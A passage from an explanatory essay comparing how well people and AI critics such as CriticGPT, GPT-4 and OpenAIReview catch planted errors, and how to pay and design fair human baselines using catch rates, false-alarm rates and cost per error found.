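4. The program chooses one critique from the 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 versions it has collected.

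The final choice is the critique with the highest value of

*R* + λ*n*

where *R* is the reward model's score, *n* is the number of quoted passages with comments, and λ is the length setting. For example, suppose the program has to choose among three drafts:

| Draft | Comments | Reward score | Total if λ = 0.1 | Total if λ = 0.3 | Total if λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 3.0 | **3.2** | 3.6 | 4.6 |
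| Medium | 4 | 2.6 | 3.0 | **3.8** | 5.8 |
| Long | 5 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.4 | **5.9** |

The medium draft has two more comments than the short one but scores 0.4 lower, so the program picks it once λ exceeds 0.2. A larger λ makes the program accept comments that the reward model rates lower, and these are more likely to be nitpicks or false alarms. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, averaging two, three, four and five comments, and used the four-comment setting for their main results.

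The length setting, λ, works much like a bonus for each comment, and the reward model's score offsets it much as a penalty for false claims does for people. But λ affects only which version the program chooses from the 28 that CriticGPT has already written. A higher λ therefore lowers CriticGPT's threshold for reporting a problem without making it search more, while a bonus can lower a person's threshold and also make them search more. To make a model search more, its developer would have to let it write more versions or use more computing power on each.

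McAleese and colleagues varied λ and found that as CriticGPT's critiques became more comprehensive, they also contained more false claims. The same search made ordinary ChatGPT more comprehensive too, but ChatGPT never became as precise as CriticGPT, so the two models differed in more than their settings. The teams' critiques were more comprehensive than a model's would be at the same rate of false claims. The researchers do not know which balance between comprehensiveness and false claims is best for producing training data.

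They did not trace a curve for the contractors, who worked under a single payment arrangement. To see why this matters, suppose the critic from the earlier example, who has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5, reads the same 100 passages as a model with the same sensitivity.

| Critic | Arrangement | Faulty passages reported | Sound passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | $5 bonus, $5 penalty | 22% | 1% |
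| Person | $5 bonus, no penalty | 89% | 40% |
| Model | One length setting | 60% | 10% |

If the tester imposed the penalty, the model would catch nearly three times as many errors as the person. Without the penalty, the person would catch about 50% more than the model. These differences don't measure the ability to tell faulty passages from sound ones, which is equal in both.

Each comparison tests the person and the model at only one threshold each for reporting an error, so it doesn't show how either would trade catches against false alarms at other thresholds. In the CriticGPT study, the contractors caught few errors and raised few false alarms. They may have been about as good as the models at telling errors from correct work, but more cautious about reporting them. They may also have been much worse at it, in which case lowering their threshold would mostly have added false alarms.

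### Radiology reports

In a test that resembled proofreading, radiologists came closer to the models' performance than OpenAI's contractors did. Roman Gertz and colleagues at University Hospital Cologne collected 200 reports on X-rays and other scans and put 150 errors into 100 of them, according to RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*. The errors included omissions, insertions, misspellings and confusions of left and right. GPT-4 and six radiologists then looked for them.

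| Reader | Errors found, out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Senior radiologists (average) | 134 (89.3%) |
| GPT-4 | 124 (82.7%) |
| Attending radiologists and residents (average) | 120 (80.0%) |

These counts, from AuntMinnie's *ChatGPT-4 matches radiologists in flagging errors on reports*, don't clearly separate GPT-4 from either group. The 95% interval around GPT-4's catch rate runs from about 76% to 88%. The catch rates also leave out any false alarms that GPT-4 or the radiologists raised in the 100 unaltered reports, and including them might change the ranking.

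The difference in speed was much larger. GPT-4 took 3.5 seconds per report at a cost of $0.03, while the fastest radiologist took 25.1 seconds at $0.42, according to the review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*. The radiologist's cost works out at about $60 an hour, which is a price for time and doesn't show that anyone could earn more by finding another error.

Diagnostic Imaging (2024) reports that the senior radiologists averaged 51.1 seconds, about twice as long as the fastest reader, and found the most errors. The others might have found more if they had spent as long, but experience could explain the difference just as well.

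Results for misspellings and swapped sides may not apply to errors that require medical judgement. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* reports that both models did badly on a harder test. The researchers made four altered copies of each of 256 reports, with one error per copy, such as a physiologically impossible finding or an inappropriate recommendation. All 1,024 altered reports contained an error, so this set could not reveal false alarms. A model that flagged every report would have scored perfectly on noticing that something was wrong.

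### Medical notes

A test on clinical notes shows how much the ranking of people and models can depend on whether false alarms count. The benchmark in *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) consists of notes that are either correct or contain one error, such as a wrong diagnosis or treatment. Annotators with medical backgrounds made some of the notes by inserting right or wrong answers into questions from medical board exams. Medical students made others by altering real hospital notes, and each of their errors had to contradict at least two other parts of the note. Of the 925 notes in the test set, 475 contained an error. Several language models read the whole test set, and two doctors read part of it.

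Ben Abacha and colleagues concluded that the doctors did better than the models, because they judged more notes correctly overall. The two doctors judged 80% and 72% of the notes correctly, and the best model by this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged 70% correctly. But o1-preview, an OpenAI model, had by far the highest catch rate.

Each reader's rate of flagging correct notes can be calculated from the published figures. For example, o1-preview was right about 624 notes. These included 452 of the 475 faulty notes, so the other 172 were correct notes that it left unflagged. It therefore wrongly flagged 278 of the 450 correct notes, or 62%. The doctors' figures below are approximate because they assume that the notes the doctors read had the same mix of errors as the whole set.

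| Reader | Faulty notes flagged | Right sentence identified | Correct notes flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 95% | 83% | 62% | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% | 54% | 22% | 1.1 |
| Doctor 1 | 81% | 66% | 22% | 1.7 |
| Doctor 2 | 71% | 66% | 28% | 1.1 |

The model o1-preview had a much higher catch rate than either doctor, but its sensitivity fell between theirs, so much of its high catch rate came from how readily it flagged notes as faulty. Claude and the first doctor flagged correct notes about equally often, but the doctor caught many more errors.

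Whether o1-preview is more useful than the first doctor depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and how many notes contain errors. In 1,000 notes of which half are faulty, it would miss about 71 fewer errors than the doctor but wrongly flag about 200 more correct notes, which is worthwhile if a missed error is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. If only 5% of the notes are faulty, it would miss about seven fewer errors and wrongly flag 380 more correct notes, so a missed error would have to be more than fifty times as bad.

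Ben Abacha and colleagues don't say how long the doctors took or how much they were paid. The doctors didn't know which notes contained errors or how many did, but nothing in the description suggests that they were rewarded for catching errors or penalized for false alarms. They may have treated missed errors and false alarms as equally bad, or followed habits from their usual work, where checking a patient's notes again takes little effort.

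Accuracy also depended on the source of the notes. o1-preview was right about 73% of the notes made from exam questions, which are public, but only 58% of those from hospital records, which are private. The second doctor was right about 69% of the exam notes and 77% of the hospital notes. o1-preview's training data may have included similar exam questions, in which case a benchmark made only from exams would have overstated its accuracy.

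### People who start from a model's review

In the CriticGPT study, contractors who started from a model's critique seldom added comments of their own. An experiment on code review found much the same, and shows how this can cancel out the model's help. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 faults in twelve short programs, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and logical errors. Then 29 developers, with an average of 11 years' programming experience, reviewed the programs in one of three ways:

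- **Alone.** The developer wrote the review from scratch.
- **With ChatGPT's review.** The developer started from a review that ChatGPT had written, and could keep, change, delete or add comments.
- **With a complete review.** The developer started from a review that named every planted fault. The researchers had written it themselves but presented it as a model's work.

| Starting point | Planted faults in the starting review (average) | Planted faults in the final review (median) | All issues in the final review (average) |
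|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 50% | 7.7 |
| ChatGPT's review | 42% | 50% | 11.8 |
| Complete review | 100% | 100% | 9.6 |

If ChatGPT and the developers had found faults independently, a developer who searched as hard as before and kept all of ChatGPT's valid finds would have ended with about 71%:

1 − (1 − 0.42) × (1 − 0.50) = 0.71

They found only 50%, so they had apparently replaced much of their own search with ChatGPT's. Tufano and colleagues also found that developers who started from a review mostly commented on the lines it mentioned. Developers working alone varied more in where they looked.

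The developers kept an average of 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised, which made their reviews longer. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. Planted faults averaged 2.2, other issues that people found themselves 1.8, and other issues from ChatGPT 1.6. The raters agreed only modestly, but the result suggests that ChatGPT added mainly minor issues.

People could recognize valid reports. When given the complete review, they usually kept every planted fault. They still saved no significant time, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

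*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) concludes that the automated review in this experiment was counterproductive, but the evidence of harm is weak because the catch rates were the same. The experiment could also have missed a sizeable effect in either direction. The 95% interval for ChatGPT's effect on the odds of finding a planted fault runs from about half to about double. For a developer who finds 50% of the faults alone, that means finding anywhere from 33% to 66% with ChatGPT.

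Pay may have affected the result. The researchers invited 82 developers by email, of whom 40 agreed and 32 finished at least one review, and their account of the recruitment mentions no payment. A developer with no reward for further finds has little reason to keep searching once the model's review has given her nine plausible issues. Even with a per-error bonus, the model's list could discourage her by making her think that few errors remain. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the model's review only after they have submitted their own, which keeps it from influencing their search.

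The labelers in the 2022 summary experiment did gain from a model's critiques. Alone, they had found only 27% of the planted flaws, compared with the developers' 50%, so there were fewer flaws they would have found themselves but might miss by relying on the model. They also saw several critiques of one short summary and only needed to recognize one that described the planted flaw.

### Research papers in 2026

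The newest results concern research papers. They show how much model critics have improved, but not whether they outperform people. Nguyen and colleagues tested several review systems on 24 of the papers in which they had planted errors. The best was OpenAIReview, an open-source program that runs on a language model of the user's choice. It reads a paper one passage at a time and compares each passage with the surrounding text and with a running summary of definitions, equations and claims. It can therefore detect, for instance, when the use of a symbol on page nine contradicts its definition on page two.

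| System | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| Reviewer3, a commercial service | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.5 with a single prompt | 59.8% |
| OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% |
| OpenAIReview, results from six models combined | 83.3% |

OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 caught 85% of the experimental errors and 83% of the false claims, but only 47% of the small changes to formulas. A running summary is little help in catching a reversed sign that contradicts only the next line.

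The number of comments explains part of the differences between systems. Reviewer3 typically writes five to ten comments on the problems it ranks as most important, while OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 wrote an average of 19 on ordinary conference papers. A typical paper in the benchmark contained 46 planted errors, so ten comments that each named a different one would catch only 22%. Reviewer3's low catch rate therefore reflects the number of comments it writes more than its ability to recognize errors.

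Combining six models raises the catch rate because they miss different errors, but it also combines their false alarms. Suppose each of six critics writes ten true comments and two false ones. The 60 true comments name only 15 different errors, while the 12 false ones are all different. With duplicates removed, the combined list has 15 true comments and 12 false ones, so its precision is 56%, compared with 83% for each critic. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure precision on the planted errors, so the number of false alarms that came with their extra 12 points is unknown.

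No people searched for these errors. The 71.6% can't fairly be compared with the roughly 30% that *BMJ* reviewers caught, because those reviewers read different papers and were advising an editor on whether to publish, while OpenAIReview's task was to list every problem. A person given that task and a bonus for each error might do much better than the *BMJ* reviewers, but nobody has tried this on the same papers.

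Nguyen and colleagues compared people and models on 70 real conference papers with no planted errors. They counted the paragraphs criticized in the official human reviews and those criticized in the combined comments of three AI systems.

| Who criticized the paragraph | Average paragraphs per paper |
|---|---|
| Both people and AI | 7.2 |
| People only | 9.0 |
| AI only | 14.7 |

Only 23% of the criticized paragraphs appeared on both lists. People wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about a paper's novelty or other matters affecting the whole paper. The AI systems wrote most of the comments on notation, claims, experiments and mathematics.

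People may criticize novelty more because they know the field better, or because a conference asks them whether a paper deserves acceptance. If the second reason matters more, a bonus for finding technical errors could shift their attention to the details, where AI now does most of the checking. The counts also don't show which comments were right. A paragraph that only AI criticized could contain an error that every person missed, or no error.

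User feedback gives some idea of how often the AI systems' complaints are wrong. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online, running on Claude Opus 4.6, and let users like or dislike each comment. Users liked 407 comments and disliked 283. A language model then sorted the disliked comments by the likely reason for the dislike, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels.

| Likely reason for the dislike | Comments |
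|---|---|
| False alarm | 109 (39%) |
| Correct, but the user dismissed it | 63 (22%) |
| Trivial nitpick | 49 (17%) |
| Unreasonable request for detail | 43 (15%) |
| Error in reading the file | 18 (6%) |
| Unclear | 1 (under 1%) |

False alarms and nitpicks account for more than half of the dislikes. If all the liked comments were sound, about 16% of the comments voted on (109 of 690) were false alarms. The true rate could be quite different, because users voted on only 2.5% of the comments they saw, and many were probably judging criticism of their own papers. An author may dislike a comment because it is right, as the 63 dismissed comments suggest, or like one that sounds convincing without checking it.

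## How to pay and test a human baseline

A human baseline is the score that people get on a test meant for AI. Researchers who collect baselines often pay partly by results. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of studies in which people make decisions with help from AI, found that most schemes tied the bonus to performance, usually accuracy. But some studies paid the bonus to everyone, which gives people no direct reason to be more careful.

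### What AI evaluations have paid

In several tests, people received a fixed fee plus a small bonus for success. In *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) and *H-ARC* (2024), they worked out the rules behind visual puzzles, and in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) they played games that came without instructions. In *ChatBench* (2025), they answered questions alone and with a chatbot. The research group Epoch AI instead held a team contest on FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, and described it in *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*

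| Test | Fixed fee | Payment for results |
|---|---|---|
| *ARC-AGI-2* | $115 to $150 for 90 minutes | $5 per task solved |
| *ARC-AGI-3* | $115 to $140 for 90 minutes | $5 per game solved |
| *H-ARC* | $10 | $1 for solving and explaining one randomly chosen task |
| *ChatBench*, second pilot | $5 | $0.10 per correct answer |
| FrontierMath contest | $150 | $1,000, $800 and $400 for the top three teams |

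These bonuses may be too small to matter much. *ChatBench* gives some evidence on this, because its second pilot had a bonus and its first did not. Accuracy was higher in the second pilot in 19 of 27 comparisons. If the bonus made no difference and the comparisons were independent, a result at least that favourable would occur less than 3% of the time. But the comparisons probably shared participants, and the researchers ran the pilots one after the other without randomly assigning people to them.

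GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level science questions, also paid its question writers bonuses when experts in the subject answered correctly and when skilled people from other fields did not. Without the condition about experts, a writer could earn a bonus with a question that nobody could answer. A tester could use similar terms to pay people who plant errors.

### Bonuses that reward giving up

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, pays much more. Its recruitment notice, *Contractor Software Engineers*, offers $100 an hour for timed work on software tasks, plus two bonuses. Anyone who completes a task earns $50 for each hour the task takes people on average, and the fastest earns another $100 per average hour. If nobody completes the task, everyone who tried splits the speed bonus equally.

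On a task that takes four hours on average, success therefore earns a $200 bonus, and the fastest success earns another $400. Suppose a contractor has already spent four hours and thinks four more would give her a 20% chance of finishing. She is too late to be the fastest, so she can expect $40 in bonuses if she stays. She can expect $220 from a new four-hour task with a 60% chance of success and a 25% chance of being fastest, so she should give up and start the new one.

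In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated METR's "time horizon" for various models, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. By the same method, the human contractors' own horizon was only about 90 minutes, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of about 110 minutes, so a careless reader could conclude that it had overtaken skilled professionals. Kwa and colleagues call the human figure artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up, as many apparently did. The scheme suited METR's purpose of timing successful attempts, but it is a poor way to measure how often people succeed.

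*ARC-AGI-3* had a similar problem. Participants could spend 20 minutes on a game before staff asked them to finish, but failed attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes. A few people raced through the games, abandoning hard ones for easier ones. The researchers excluded their sessions and thought they had misunderstood the incentive. But skipping hard games can be a sensible way to earn more when every game pays $5 and all of them share one 90-minute session.

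A planted-error test can avoid this by giving each document its own time slot. A reviewer may stop early and rest, but the next document opens only when the slot ends, so stopping early doesn't earn her more bonuses.

### Which people, and how many at once

The choice of people can matter as much as their pay. When METR's contractors fixed problems in one of its own programs, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A study should therefore report whether its critics already knew the material.

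A human baseline should also give people and the model the same number of attempts. In the FrontierMath contest, eight teams had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. The average team solved 19%, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, and the teams combined solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. The combined score reflects eight attempts at each problem, while the model had one. A tester who pools the faults found by three reviewers should also pool those found in three runs of the model.

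Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in 2025, argued that researchers need to collect and report them more rigorously, and proposed a checklist for doing so. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a 2025 standard for reporting tests of dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, researchers should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. A planted-error study should also publish the exact payment offer.

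### A test with three payment offers

Suppose a company claims that its model critic finds more bugs than professional programmers do. The test below would check this claim. All its numbers are invented.

The tester collects 70 short programs and has specialists plant one bug in a copy of each. The originals serve as clean controls. She recruits 210 programmers who have passed a paid trial task. Each reads 12 programs in 30-minute slots, six altered and six original, and never sees both versions of a program. A computer assigns 70 programmers at random to each offer:

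| Offer | Fixed fee | Each accepted report | Each false report | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | $360 | $0 | $0 | $360 |
| Bonus | $250 | $20 | $0 | $360 |
| Bonus and penalty | $304 | $20 | −$20 | $360 |

The two groups' expected earnings are equal because higher pay alone might raise effort, as the unconditional dollar did for the proofreaders. The tester needs a pilot to set the fees. Here the pilot suggests that the bonus group will average 5.5 accepted reports, and the penalty group 4.6 accepted and 1.8 false ones. Nitpicks are neither paid nor penalized. Without the penalty, a report that takes $1 worth of time to write is worth sending if its writer is at least 5% confident in it. The penalty raises that threshold to 52.5%.

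People must not choose between the offers, because careful reviewers might pick the bonus. In their image experiment, Ho and colleagues paid workers five cents to join a list for future tasks. They then randomly assigned each person on the list to one offer, the only one that person could see. The tester should also report how many people in each group declined or dropped out, since a penalty may drive away cautious reviewers.

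Reviewers rate their confidence in each report from 0 to 100, and the rating doesn't affect their pay. The model reads both versions of every program in separate sessions, with the same instructions, at three length settings. Adjudicators then judge all the reports in a common format, without knowing whether a person or the model wrote each one.

### Comparing critics at equal false-alarm rates

The tester plots the catch rate against the average number of false alarms per program.

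| Critic | Catch rate | False alarms per program |
|---|---|---|
| People, flat pay | 40% | 0.3 |
| People, bonus | 55% | 0.9 |
| People, bonus and penalty | 46% | 0.15 |
| Model, short setting | 45% | 0.3 |
| Model, medium setting | 60% | 0.9 |
| Model, long setting | 70% | 2.0 |

When the model and people raise false alarms at the same rate, the model leads by only five percentage points, both against people on flat pay (0.3 false alarms per program) and against people with a bonus (0.9). The company could truthfully announce that its model caught 70% of the bugs and people only 40%, but the model raised 2.0 false alarms per program to reach 70%, almost seven times as many as those people did. Nobody knows what people would catch at 2.0, because no group reported that freely.

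Radiology researchers use the same kind of plot, called a free-response ROC curve, to compare readers who mark suspicious spots on scans. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* used it to compare people with a model on artificial nodules. *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS* explains that researchers draw the curve from the readers' confidence levels. They first count only the marks that readers were surest of, then add the less certain ones step by step, so a single group can supply a whole curve.

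### Lower threshold or extra search

In the example, the bonus raised the catch rate by 15 points but tripled the false alarms. To find out why, the tester drops the bonus group's least confident reports until its false-alarm rate matches the flat-pay group's. The table gives two possible outcomes.

| Bonus group's reports that count | False alarms per program | Catch rate if only the threshold fell | Catch rate if people searched more |
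|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9 | 55% | 55% |
| At least 50% sure | 0.6 | 48% | 54% |
| At least 75% sure | 0.3 | 40% | 52% |
| At least 90% sure | 0.15 | 31% | 46% |

If the bonus only lowered people's threshold for reporting an error, the bonus group catches 40% of the planted errors at 0.3 false alarms per program, the same as people on flat pay. Its 15-point gain then came from reporting hunches. If the bonus made people search more, the group catches 52% at that false-alarm rate, so about 12 of the 15 points came from better searching.

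Extra search would also change how the model compares with people. At 0.3 false alarms per program, the model's 45% would beat people on flat pay but not people with a bonus. At 0.9, the model would still beat both groups, so which critic is better would depend on how many false alarms the user can tolerate.

This method works even if reviewers exaggerate their confidence. With extra search, only 72% of the reports that the bonus group rated "at least 90% sure" are real, but this does no harm because the tester matches the groups on false alarms and uses the ratings only to rank reports. Careless ratings are a bigger problem. If people rate almost at random, dropping the low-rated reports removes many real finds, and the tester can mistake extra search for a lower threshold.

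The penalty group provides a check that doesn't depend on ratings. Its members caught more bugs than people on flat pay (46% against 40%) and raised half as many false alarms. If they had only changed their threshold for reporting a bug, both figures would have risen or fallen together, so they must have searched better.

*Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, a laboratory study, shows what a change of threshold can look like. Radiologists read the same kind of breast X-rays freely and then under limits that let them call back only 15% or 10% of cases. The limits significantly changed the share of cancers they caught and the share of healthy cases they cleared. A summary of the free-response curve did not change significantly (p = 0.403), as one would expect if only the threshold had moved, but a simpler summary that ignores the location of the marks did (p =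 0.003). The tester should therefore choose her measure before seeing the results.

### Cost per error caught

The cost of a find includes the time someone spends checking false reports:

cost per error = (pay or computing cost + number of reports × cost of checking one) / real errors found

Suppose each set of 12 programs contains ten real bugs, six planted and four native, and each critic finds both kinds at the same rate. The model costs $1 per program, and checking a report takes a programmer 15 minutes, which costs $20 at $80 an hour.

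| Critic | Real bugs found | False alarms | Pay or computing | Checking | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, flat pay | 4.0 | 3.6 | $360 | $152 | $128 |
| People, bonus | 5.5 | 10.8 | $360 | $326 | $125 |
| People, bonus and penalty | 4.6 | 1.8 | $360 | $128 | $106 |
| Model, short setting | 4.5 | 3.6 | $12 | $162 | $39 |
| Model, medium setting | 6.0 | 10.8 | $12 | $336 | $58 |
| Model, long setting | 7.0 | 24.0 | $12 | $620 | $90 |

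The averages don't show how much the last few bugs cost to find. Removing the penalty adds 0.9 bugs for $198, or $220 each. Moving the model from medium to long adds one bug for $284. Either change may be worth the money if a missed bug could shut down a hospital's computers, but may not be if it would only misalign a button.

The ranking also depends on the cost of checking reports. If each report takes three hours to check, as some did at curl, checking it costs $240. People with the penalty then find bugs for about $412 each, slightly less than the model's $435 at its short setting, because they send so few false reports.

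Planting errors makes the cost per bug found look lower than it is in ordinary work. If reviewers on flat pay had only the four native bugs to find and raised the same number of false alarms, they would find 1.6 bugs at $290 each.

### Instructions, pilots and native errors

All three groups should get the same instructions: some programs contain bugs the tester added, some may contain none, and reviewers should report every significant bug. Ho and colleagues did not tell their proofreaders that the typos were planted, and telling reviewers may make them more alert than usual. That is acceptable here because the test measures how much they can find. The tester should not reveal that each altered program has only one planted bug, because a reviewer who knew might stop after finding it.

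Before the main test, a pilot can check whether more time helps. The tester can have each reviewer hand in a list after 15 minutes and add to it after 30 and 45, rather than comparing fast reviewers with slow ones. If the average catch rate goes from 25% to 40% to 42%, a 30-minute slot is long enough. If it barely rises after 15 minutes, a bonus for searching longer probably won't help, although it might make people concentrate harder.

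Native bugs should earn the same $20 as planted ones, but adjudicators must then check every claim before the tester can pay. She could instead pay for a random selection, as *H-ARC* did. For example, she could draw four of each reviewer's 12 programs after the reviews are in, and triple the bonus and the penalty to $60 for those four. Expected pay stays the same, and adjudicators have about a third as many claims to settle. However, actual pay will vary more, which could make nervous reviewers report less.

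A bonus also gives people a reason to cheat by asking a language model for help. For most tasks, METR allowed its contractors to use the internet but not language models. It recorded their screens and discarded attempts that broke the rules. Without such checks, the human baseline may partly reflect a language model's work.

### How many people and programs

If the tester expects catch rates of *p*₁ and *p*₂ in two groups, the number of independent readings of altered programs she needs per group is roughly

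*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 level. To tell 52% from 40%, she needs about 267 readings. But six readings by one person are not independent, because some people are better than others. If the correlation between a person's results is 0.1, the requirement rises by a factor of 1 + 5 × 0.1, or 1.5, to 400 readings. At six readings each, that takes 67 people per group, which the example rounds up to 70.

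The tester also needs enough different bugs, or her result may apply only to the few she planted. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used 145 planted errors and grouped its results by error to account for this. *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS* treated both its readers and its cases as samples from larger populations. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* cites advice to use at least four readers in studies of this kind, and used 17 readers and 500 cases. Four readers may be enough to estimate how well radiologists do on average, but far too few to compare payment offers, because each reader receives only one.

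The example would cost $75,600 in pay, plus about $42,000 for checking if adjudicators reviewed every report. Smaller effects cost much more to detect. If a bonus raised the catch rate from 40% by only 6.5 points, as it did among the proofreaders, the tester would need about 227 people per group. A study with 20 people per group could easily miss such an effect, so a null result would not justify assuming that people had done their best work for flat pay.
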